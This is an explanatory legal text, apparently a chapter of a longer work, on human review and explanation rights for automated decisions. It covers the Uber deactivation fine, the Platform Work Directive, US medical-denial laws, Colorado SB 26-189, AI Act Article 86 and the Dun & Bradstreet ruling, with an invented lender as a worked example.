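The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced the fine on 21 August 2026.

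*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority, the CNIL, describes the history of the case. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, brought the CNIL a collective complaint on behalf of 171 drivers. The complaint also concerned the information Uber gave the drivers and its transfers of their data outside the EU. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The AP had already fined Uber €10 million and €290 million over the other parts of the complaint.

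Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily suspended a driver's account when it detected signs of fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found no human intervention in any of these decisions. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

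On these findings, the deactivations met all three conditions of Article 22(1). Deactivating an account was a decision, software made it alone, and a driver without an account could not earn money through Uber. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first.

Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also said that few drivers were affected, since 126 people in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

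The dispute about permanent deactivation is factual, and a court can examine the evidence in Uber's records. Temporary suspensions raise a legal question, because a short one could be too minor to count as a significant effect. Losing an hour's work on a quiet afternoon might be too minor, but losing a weekend's income because software misread a detour around roadworks probably is not, and the driver has lost that income by the time anyone reviews the account. Human review before a permanent deactivation would not remedy the earlier automated suspension.

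The figure of 126 drivers is a poor guide to the total because it covers one year and only low ratings, while the AP's case covers five calendar years and includes suspected fraud. The AP has not published its own total, so the number of drivers involved in the case it fined is unknown.

Recital 71 accepts automated decisions for monitoring fraud only where EU or national law expressly authorises them, even if Uber also argues that fraud calls for speed. The lender's separate fraud detector is outside the AI Act's high-risk list, but Article 22 can still apply if the detector blocks applicants without anyone looking at their cases.

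The AP based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) calculates the penalty at about 1.85% of that turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and the EDPB noted in October that there was no final court decision. Sterling pointed out that courts often reduce or overturn such fines after years of appeals.

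### Closing a platform worker's account

The Platform Work Directive, a newer EU law adopted in 2024, would avoid some of the arguments in the Uber case. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform, or any other decision that causes them equivalent harm. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees.

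Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent, and it applies to any account suspension, so nobody has to prove that a particular one was significant. A platform can still use software to flag a driver for suspected fraud, but a person must decide whether to block the account.

The directive also requires the platform to explain to the worker any decision that an automated system took or supported. If the decision restricts, suspends or terminates the worker's account, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a sufficiently precise and substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation.

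None of this guarantees that the first person to look at a case will think about it. An employee could confirm 300 flagged suspensions in a morning with little thought, and each would still formally count as a human decision. The directive partly guards against this by requiring platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and by protecting those people from dismissal for doing so.

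Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Drivers generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private platform, so their position depends on whether their country met the deadline and how its law defines a human decision.

### Denials of medical care

Several American states also allow only a person to deny health insurance coverage for a treatment on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. US health insurers often require a doctor to get approval before a patient receives an expensive treatment. An AI system can compare the request with the patient's records and the insurer's criteria in seconds.

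California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The ban on delay matters because a system that never denied care could still leave difficult requests waiting until patients gave up.

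Texas's Senate Bill 815, passed in 2025, prohibits automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", but lets insurers use them for administrative support and fraud detection. Arizona's House Bill 2175, from the same year, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source.

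The Arizona wording deals most directly with the operator who approves everything, since a director who signs whatever the system proposes breaks the rule even if qualified to make the denials. It is also the hardest to enforce, because an inspector can easily check a director's licence but needs time stamps, notes and a record of disagreements to tell whether the director exercised any judgement. Under the Texas wording, it isn't obvious whether a system partly made the determination if its summary of a patient's file led a doctor to refuse treatment.

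These laws also leave out many patients because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. An employee's protection can therefore depend on how the employer finances the plan.

### Why approvals can stay automated

The rules on platform accounts and medical denials apply only when the decision goes against someone. A platform can let software reopen an account, and an insurer can generally let software approve a routine scan. California's text is a little ambiguous, because "determination of medical necessity" could include an approval, but its explicit ban on AI covers only denying, delaying and modifying care.

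Legislators have good reasons to require a doctor's review for denials but not for approvals. A patient whose insurer approves a scan in seconds gains nothing from waiting two days for a doctor to agree. Clinicians also have limited time, and confirming approvals would leave them less of it for reviewing denials. The rule also gives the insurer a reason to approve simple requests, because only denials require a doctor's time.

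Article 22 of the GDPR is broader because it does not mention adverse outcomes. Approving a loan has a legal effect because it leads to a contract, and the ICO lists both approving and refusing a benefit or licence as examples of legal effects under the UK definition. A lender in the EU therefore needs an exception for automated approvals as well as refusals.

Suppose the lender had to follow a rule like the ones for medical denials. Its officers would have to read the 2,400 refusals, and could in principle approve the 800 applicants who would have repaid. The other 7,600 applicants would get their loans automatically, including 400 who would not repay. Some of those 400 would have been better off with a refusal, because they would end up with a debt they can't pay and a damaged credit record. Approvals can do similar harm elsewhere, as when an insurer's system approves an operation the patient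 doesn't need, or a platform's system readmits a driver who is dangerous to passengers.

The asymmetry also affects the refusals that people do review. If software approves every applicant it rates as acceptable, the officers see only those it has rated as bad risks. They never see an ordinary good application for comparison, and they know the system's rating before they open each file.

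## How an adverse outcome leads to human review

The medical denial laws require a person to make every refusal. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 lets a lender refuse people automatically and provides for human review only if a refused applicant asks for it. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the new statute replaces the earlier law's risk-management and impact-assessment duties with notices and explanations. Protection therefore depends more on what happens after a decision.

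The statute leaves much of the procedure to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by the same date. The office published a first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in August and a revised draft on 6 October. The August draft sets deadlines and standards for reviewers, but the final rules may change them.

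### Which refusals qualify

An applicant can ask for a review if an automated output "materially influenced" a decision that went against them. The Colorado General Assembly defines this as an output that is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects its outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The decision must also concern one of seven areas, which include lending, employment, housing and insurance, and the invented lender's refusals meet these conditions.

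Refused applicants in Colorado would still qualify for a review if a loan officer read every file, as long as the score affected the result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the state's law covers tools that only guide or assist a decision. In the EU, by contrast, the lender can take its refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR by giving its officers a meaningful role in the decision.

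Outsiders can't easily tell whether a score affected a decision, so the October draft presumes that it did if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker looked at it and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a trained officer who reached the same conclusion independently. The objection has some force because careful officers will often agree with a good system. But the lender has the evidence of how its officers work, while an applicant who had to prove influence would have almost no evidence. The draft also lets the lender rebut the presumption by showing that its officers independently reviewed substantial information.

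The statute leaves out some decisions. Fraud prevention does not count as a consequential decision, so an applicant blocked by a lender's fraud detector has no right to a review. Insurers already subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms count as compliant. Hospitals and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are largely exempt except as employers.

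### From the refusal to the request

Suppose the lender refuses a Colorado applicant on 11 January 2027 because her score of 588 is below the threshold of 600. The lender had to give notice beforehand that it would use the system, and a prominent link on the application page was enough to do so.

The lender then has 30 days from the decision, until 10 February, to send her a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's part in it. The same disclosure must explain her rights and how to find out more, including which system the lender used and where it got her data. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires US lenders to send a notice when they refuse credit, and the lender can add Colorado's information to that notice.

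After that, nothing more happens unless the applicant requests human review. The statute sets no deadline for her request. Under the August draft, the lender must offer at least two ways to submit the request, accept it at any time of day, and let her explain what she disputes and attach evidence. The lender cannot require her to open a new account to submit it.

The draft would also suspend an adverse outcome, where possible, while the applicant waits for a correction or a review. This helps people who could lose something they already have, such as a tenant whose landlord has decided not to renew the lease. It does little for the loan applicant, because suspending a refusal doesn't give her any money. If she wanted the loan to repair the car she drives to work, she may have to borrow elsewhere on worse terms before the review is finished.

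### Correcting the data

The applicant asks for her data and finds an unpaid debt of $6,000 that belongs to someone with a similar name. The new statute entitles her to instructions for requesting and correcting her data, but the correction itself follows the state's existing privacy law. The August draft gives the lender up to 45 days to tell her what it has done. If the lender got the debt record from someone else and has no documents to support it, her statement that the record is wrong is enough. If the lender has documents, which might include a credit agency's report, she may need proof, such as a letter from the company owed the money.

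Correcting the lender's copy of the applicant's data does not correct the credit agency's, so the next lender could refuse her for the same reason. Where a lender doesn't hold or control the relevant data, the October draft would require it to give her, within 15 days, a list of every third party that does. Crenshaw argues that lenders cannot trace every vendor that quickly and should have 45 days to name only the one that supplied the data to them directly. That name would be enough if the mistake began at the credit agency, but if the agency had copied the debt from another company's records, the applicant would have to trace it further herself.

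Once the lender has corrected the data, she can ask it to reconsider. The August draft defines reconsideration as performing the decision process again with the correct data, which does not require human judgement. The system could score her again, and if she now gets 640, the lender approves the loan. If she is still below 600, she can dispute only the system's inference about her. The right to correction does not cover scores or predictions, so she needs a person to review the decision.

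### What the reviewer can change

The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. At the lender, this could mean leaving the refusal in place, offering a smaller loan or granting the loan requested. The statute also requires the reviewer to be trained, to consider relevant and available primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. The applicant's payslips and bank statements would be primary evidence, whereas the score is the system's conclusion. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the system's intended use, limitations and the main factors behind the output.

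Under the August draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers may not steer the reviewer, and no automated decision-making tool may assist in the review. The lender has to acknowledge the request within 10 days and answer it within 45. The American Financial Services Association, a trade body for lenders, says in its comment *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) that these periods match California's privacy law. If the applicant asks for a review on 15 February, she should have an answer by 1 April, 80 days after the refusal. The answer must give reasons that relate to her evidence, not just describe the system's general logic.

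The reviewer first has to decide what kind of review could change the outcome. If the system seems to have malfunctioned, the lender can fix it and run the process again. If the system lacked important information or the case is unusual, the reviewer should look at the applicant's evidence.

One of the Colorado Department of Law's examples shows how limited the review can be. A shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal. The Department considers no further review necessary because the system functioned as expected.

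A reviewer who followed the store-card example would confirm nearly all of the hypothetical lender's 800 wrongful refusals, because those applicants scored below the threshold and nothing malfunctioned. The example is also hard to reconcile with the statute's requirements to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. One could defend it by arguing that a minimum score is the shop's policy, and that waiving it for customers who complain would be unfair to those who don't. But on that view, a review can detect malfunctions but not bad predictions.

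In another of the Department's examples, a landlord's system wrongly predicts that a tenant with a perfect payment record will stop paying rent. The reviewer has to audit the system and, if the landlord can't correct it, look at the tenant's evidence afresh. It isn't obvious why a loan applicant with equally good evidence should get a less thorough review.

The statute requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may limit what a lender has to do. Under the August draft, whether a review is reasonable depends on factors such as the harm to the applicant, whether it can be reversed, the cost of the review and the size of the deployer. The deployer has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when someone is severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need, such as housing. That presumption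 probably doesn't cover a personal loan, but the lender would still struggle to show that ten minutes of a loan officer's time is too much. It would have a better argument against auditing the whole system over one small loan.

The two sides disagree about whether the reviewer rules go too far. Crenshaw considers the October version stricter than the statute, which the Chamber reads as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override. In that reading, the Chamber omits the statute's requirements on evidence and on not defaulting to the output. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, testified at the public hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

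### If the lender ignores the request

The applicant cannot sue the lender under SB 26-189, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a business notice and 60 days to fix the violation, if it can be fixed. Businesses that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this grace period. The applicant keeps any rights she has under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

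Enforcement may be limited at first. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the new statute in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Neither side can rely on that promise, so the Chamber asked for a binding twelve-month delay. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also objected to the tight schedule at the October hearing.

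A lawsuit by the AI developer xAI adds to the uncertainty. xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law, which SB 26-189 replaces, and Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended as a result. The new statute drops much of the old one, so it is unclear how much of the challenge survives, or whether the suspension would protect a lender that ignored requests in January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a lender would be unwise to plan for a later date.

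### Other routes to a reviewer

People elsewhere may get human review under different rules. Article 22(3) of the GDPR and Article 22C of the UK GDPR provide for human intervention in automated decisions that the law permits. California's privacy regulations let a business offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out. The EU also has special rules for consumer loans, in Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), and for online platforms, in Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act.

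| Law | Role of automation | Must the result be adverse? | Must the person allege an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output materially influenced the decision | Yes | No |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Decision was solely automated | No | No |
| UK Article 22C | Decision was solely automated | No | No |
| California regulations | Decision had no human involvement | No | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessment involved automated processing | No | No |
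| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | None needed in the original decision | Yes, for the person who complains | Yes, in substance |

When a company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A loan applicant can use these rights whether the lender refused the loan or approved it at a high interest rate. The lender normally has one month to respond but can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. In the UK, Article 22C provides similar safeguards and also requires the company to give people information about the decisions it has made about them.

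Neither article helps an applicant if a loan officer played a meaningful part in the refusal.

The Consumer Credit Directive closes that gap for many borrowers in the EU. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The applicant has these rights even if an officer read the score and made the final decision, because "involves" is much broader than "solely". A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant about any automated processing, the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The details depend on national law.

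California's regulations take effect on the same day as Colorado's statute. They apply only if a business uses a system to make a significant decision without human involvement. The business must then either let people opt out and decide their cases by another process, or let them appeal the result to a person with authority to overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a business need not offer either option for some systems that only assess a candidate's ability for a job or a course, provided the systems work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

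The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. The appeal is likely to be cheaper, because everyone who opts out needs a human decision, whereas few people will appeal against an approval. But applicants who appeal have to live with the automated refusal in the meantime, which they would have avoided by opting out. The regulations also cover less lending than they appear to, because California's privacy law exempts small businesses and personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of the data in a consumer loan application.

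Under the Digital Services Act, human review starts with a complaint. If a platform removes a post, suspends an account or refuses to act on a report of illegal content, the person concerned can complain free of charge for at least six months, whether a moderator or software made the decision. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not reach it by automated means alone. The platform must reverse its original decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think it was wrong. Of these laws, this one comes closest to making an error the trigger for human review, although the person only has to allege the error, not prove it. This approach suits content moderation because the user can see the post and argue about it, while a person refused a loan has no repayment record to show that the refusal was wrong.

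### How many mistakes would appeals correct?

The invented lender refused 2,400 people, 800 of them wrongly. If 5% of the 2,400 appeal, the lender has 120 cases to review. If a third of those people were wrongly refused, the same share as among all refusals, and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the review corrects 40 refusals. The other 760 wrongly refused applicants remain refused.

Review corrects a wrong refusal only if the person appeals and the reviewer recognises the error. Here, 5% of the 800 people wrongly refused appeal, so a reviewer who recognises every error would correct 40 refusals. One who recognises only a quarter of the errors would correct 10. The lower figure is more realistic, because a file rarely shows whether someone would have repaid.

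People with good cases may be more likely to appeal. But even if all 120 appeals came from people who were wrongly refused, a perfect reviewer would correct only 120 of the 800 wrong refusals, or 15%. To correct half of them, the lender would need at least 400 appeals, or one for every six refusals.

Health insurance data give some idea of how often people appeal. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled people. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that these plans fully or partly denied about 4.1 million requests for advance approval of care in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the plans overturned about 81% of the appealed denials, at least in part. About 9% of all denials therefore changed on appeal.

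These figures combine denials that involved software with those that didn't, so they do not isolate AI decisions. The 81% can't be applied to denials that nobody appealed, because doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win. A plan may also reverse a denial because missing medical records have arrived, in which case its first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence it had.

The roughly 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed are still a reason for concern. If just one in ten was wrong, that would be about 360,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the 380,000 denials the plans overturned. Many errors can therefore go unexamined even when appeals have a high success rate.

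### Review on request or review for everyone

The most obvious argument for reviewing refusals only on request is that it takes less time. At ten minutes a case, the lender would spend 20 hours on 120 appeals and 400 hours on all 2,400 refusals. But the saving comes entirely from reviewing fewer cases. If a third of each group were wrongly refused and the reviewer caught every mistake, each correction would take 30 minutes either way. Review on request takes less time per correction only if the people who appeal are more likely to have been wrongly refused, or if what they tell the reviewer makes mistakes easier to find.

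The second condition is often met, and this is a better argument than cost. The applicant with the $6,000 debt on her record knows it isn't hers. An officer who reviewed her file without hearing from her would see the debt, find that the system had counted it correctly and confirm the refusal. Other applicants may know they started a better-paid job last week or that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. An automatic review can't use any of this unless the lender contacts the applicants first.

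Reviewing refusals only on request is also faster for most applicants. If officers had to read all 2,400 refusals before the letters went out, the 1,600 people the system had correctly refused would wait longer for the same answer. The delay would also hold up those who might get a loan elsewhere.

The argument for automatic review is that it also reaches people who don't appeal. They may have weak cases, but they may also lack time, confidence or fluent English, or not realise that an AI system was involved. Binns's objection about the resources needed for a successful challenge is especially strong in lending, because people who urgently need money are least able to wait 45 days for an answer. An automatic review would treat them the same as applicants who know how to complain.

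Automatic review is most useful for mistakes that are visible in the file but not to the applicant. If the lender's system mistakenly applied last year's threshold, an officer could notice at once, but the applicant would see only a refusal. A poor prediction from accurate data is harder to correct, whether review is automatic or requested by the applicant, because the officer has no new information and the applicant may have no specific fact to dispute.

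The number of mistakes an appeal process finds therefore depends partly on what applicants know when they are refused. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people invited to appeal also need to know why the decision went against them, so that they can look for mistakes and raise an objection that could change the result. The applicant with someone else's debt on her record could do this only because she asked for her data. If the letter had given "credit history" as the reason and she had accepted that, she would have had no particular reason to ask.

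## The explanation owed to the affected person

An applicant who reads "credit history" in a refusal letter learns almost nothing she can check. A scorecard, which adds up points, shows what a more useful explanation would contain. Suppose the lender uses one with points learned from past loans and approves anyone who scores at least 60. The applicant gets 40 points for her income and 30 for her time in her job, but loses 20 for a late payment on her credit record. Her total is 50, so the lender refuses the loan.

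If the lender gives her these figures, she can work out that she would have scored 70 without the late payment. That record decided the outcome, so she should ask which account it concerns and when the payment was due. She can check her income and job dates too, but a mistake there matters only if it lowered her score by at least 10 points.

If the late payment was hers, she knows that disputing the record is pointless. If it belongs to someone with a similar name, her request for an explanation becomes a claim that the lender relied on wrong data. The scorecard cannot settle that claim, because its data attributes the late payment to her. A person has to compare names, addresses and account numbers and decide whose record it is.

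### Article 86, phrase by phrase

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, an affected person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The person must request the explanation, and Article 86 sets no deadline for it, whereas the Colorado lender must send its explanation within 30 days without being asked. The legal opinion *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), published by Austria's social affairs ministry, calls this the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The Commission had drafted the Act as a product safety law, and the European Parliament added the right late.

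The right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, on critical infrastructure. Someone affected by a decision that relied on an AI medical device has no right under Article 86 if the device is high-risk only through the product route. A system that the provider has properly exempted under Article 6(3), for instance because it only sorts files, probably falls outside too. But Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that a deployer cannot avoid having to explain a decision by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for a minor task. Otherwise any deployer could avoid the duty by making that claim.

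The deployer must also have made the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. Recital 171 narrows this to decisions based mainly on the output, so a lender could argue that it owes no explanation because its loan officers gave the score only a third of the weight. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a broader reading that includes any use that could by its nature substantially influence the result. They argue that the SCHUFA judgment already extended the GDPR to scores that largely determine a decision, so a narrow reading would leave Article 86 with little to add. Their reading also fits the text of the article, which doesn't contain the word "mainly". Under this reading, a refused applicant can get an explanation even if an officer read the whole file and made a real decision.

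Article 86 may leave a gap when a lender buys scores from an agency that runs the system itself. The article covers only decisions made by the system's deployer, but the lender makes the decision and the agency may be the deployer. A court could close the gap by treating the lender as a user of the system, or by treating the score as a decision, as the CJEU did in SCHUFA.

A person has a right to an explanation only if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. They must also believe that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this depends on the person's own view, a lender that turns down a loan application can't reject a request for an explanation because it thinks the refusal was fair, and the applicant doesn't have to allege an error. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, most commentators think a purely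 favourable decision gives no right to an explanation, even if it has a legal effect.

Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, defend limiting the right to an explanation to decisions with harmful effects, because explanations cost money to produce. Their example is Corti, software that analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. If it misses a cardiac arrest, they argue, the caller is no worse off than without the software. That is true only if the person taking the call listens as carefully when the software doesn't flag a cardiac arrest as they would without it.

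The Act doesn't define the "main elements" of a decision. Dirutigliano and Baldini suggest that an explanation should identify the data that significantly influenced the decision, how those data shaped the result, the rules the deployer applied and a causal account that connects them. In the scorecard case, the lender could cover both parts of Article 86 in four lines by writing that the system calculated a score of 50 from three facts, that the lender refuses anyone below 60, that an officer read the file and agreed, and that the late payment made the difference.

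Such an explanation is harder to write if the lender bought the system and knows little about how it works. Article 86 places the duty on the deployer and doesn't mention the provider. Dirutigliano and Baldini think the Act's rules on what providers must tell deployers are insufficient, so the lender may have to get the information it needs by contract, often from a company with more bargaining power. They also criticise the lack of a clear route to court and of any measurable standard, citing a comparison with telling drivers to go slowly without setting a speed limit.

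Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little for a personal loan under the Consumer Credit Directive, which has its own right to an explanation. It could matter more for mortgages, jobs, university places and public benefits. EU or national law can also make exceptions to Article 86.

### Has Article 86 started to apply?

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date of application in the amended EU AI Act's *Article 113*. It is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. For the uses listed in Annex III, the postponement to December 2027 covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the same limit, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies against assuming a blanket extension.

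However, Article 86 refers to a "high-risk AI system", and a system gets that status from Article 6, which is postponed. One could reply that a listing in Annex III is enough, and that lawmakers, who listed the postponed provisions precisely, would have included Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. But the exceptions in Article 6(3) are postponed too, so if an Annex III listing were enough, people could demand explanations about file-sorting tools now and lose that right in December 2027, which lawmakers are unlikely to have intended.

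The better view is therefore that Article 86 is in force but has no practical effect on these systems until 2 December 2027. An applicant can try to rely on it earlier, but the lender will probably object. Even after that date, a lender might argue that the exemption for systems already on the market also releases it from Article 86.

The delay also affects how people find out that they can ask. Article 26(11), which is in the postponed part of Chapter III, will require deployers to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. For people who only suspect that such a system was involved, Wendehorst and Dorffner propose that objective signs, such as how common these systems are in the industry, should be enough to make the company account for how it decided. They add that courts shouldn't demand too much, because it is hard to prove that a system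 was not used.

### A refused phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR already entitles people subject to automated decision-making under Article 22 to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included a right to have an individual decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

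A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had already told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that because of trade secrets it did not have to tell her more.

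An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the agency gave CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, considered the agency's duty fulfilled. CK then asked Vienna's Administrative Court to enforce the ruling. That court noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused a €10 contract.

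The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her verify this, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

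The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. But complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. The Court suggested that telling the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result could be enough.

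A statement such as "without the late payment, you would have scored 70" would fit that suggestion. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. A separate part of Article 15 entitles the applicant to a copy of her data, which she can use to check the late payment itself.

The word "actually" matters most for someone in CK's position. The agency had to give her access to the assessment it had actually made and explain why that assessment differed from the good score it had shown her. Without this duty, a company could comply with the law by clearly explaining a calculation it never used.

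### Trade secrets

The agency's objection about trade secrets has a reasonable basis, because a lender that publishes its full scorecard lets competitors copy it and applicants shape their answers to get a higher score. Under the GDPR, access to data should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets, but protecting those rights must not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

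If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, the Court requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. EU countries can't settle the outcome in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when access would endanger a business secret.

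This procedure also helps verify the agency's account. CK could not test it without seeing other people's scores, but a judge can examine those scores without passing them on. The procedure is slow, however, and an applicant for a small loan will usually have gone elsewhere before a judge reviews the case. Most explanations shouldn't need it. For example, the scorecard applicant learns three point values and a threshold, from which a competitor could reconstruct very little.

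### What Austrian courts did next

The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so the Vienna court had to apply the ruling to CK's case. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), which had first ordered the agency to provide an explanation, wrote to the trade body for financial service providers within two weeks of the ruling about requests for information on credit scoring.

The Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment in a separate case on 28 May 2025, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports. A credit agency had denied making automated decisions about a man who asked for his data in 2018. The proceedings showed that in 2016 and 2018 it had given companies scores that rated his creditworthiness as very good. The agency claimed trade secrecy but never gave the court the supposedly secret information, despite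 repeated requests. The judges gave it four weeks to explain the procedure and principles it had applied.

In another Austrian case, a redacted decision published by noyb (2025) found that a company had breached Article 22 by automatically calculating and passing on a score called RiskIndicator. The company had also failed to tell the person, without waiting to be asked, that it was making automated decisions and how they worked.

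Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited the duty to explain. Its judgment of 11 June 2026 concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain the score without establishing whether anyone had made a decision about this man. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the order because Article 15(1)(h) requires an actual automated decision with a significant effect, not just the possibility of one.

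The limit follows from the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which refers to Article 22 decisions. But it is hard on people who never learn that there was a decision. If an online shop doesn't show "pay later" to customers with low scores, they may think the shop doesn't offer it to anyone, and they could find it difficult to show that a score had disadvantaged them.

### When the system is not a scorecard

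The scorecard is easy to explain because each fact has a fixed number of points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one fact depends on others. Suppose a more complex system considers a late payment and a recent change of job together and gives these scores, with the threshold still at 60:

| Late payment | Recent job change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70 |
| Yes | No | 52 |
| No | Yes | 52 |
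| Yes | Yes | 50 |

An applicant with both a late payment and a job change scores 50. To explain this, the lender could use feature attribution, which divides a score among the facts that contributed to it. One common method, Shapley values, averages a fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added. Adding the late payment first lowers the score by 18 points, from 70 to 52. Adding it second lowers the score by 2 points, from 52 to 50. The late payment is therefore assigned the average, 10 points, and the job change also gets 10.

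The two attributions are calculated correctly and add up to the full 20 points. But without the late payment, the applicant would score 52 and still be refused. If she reads the attributions like a scorecard, she will expect to score 60 and get the loan. She could then spend weeks proving that the payment wasn't hers and be refused again.

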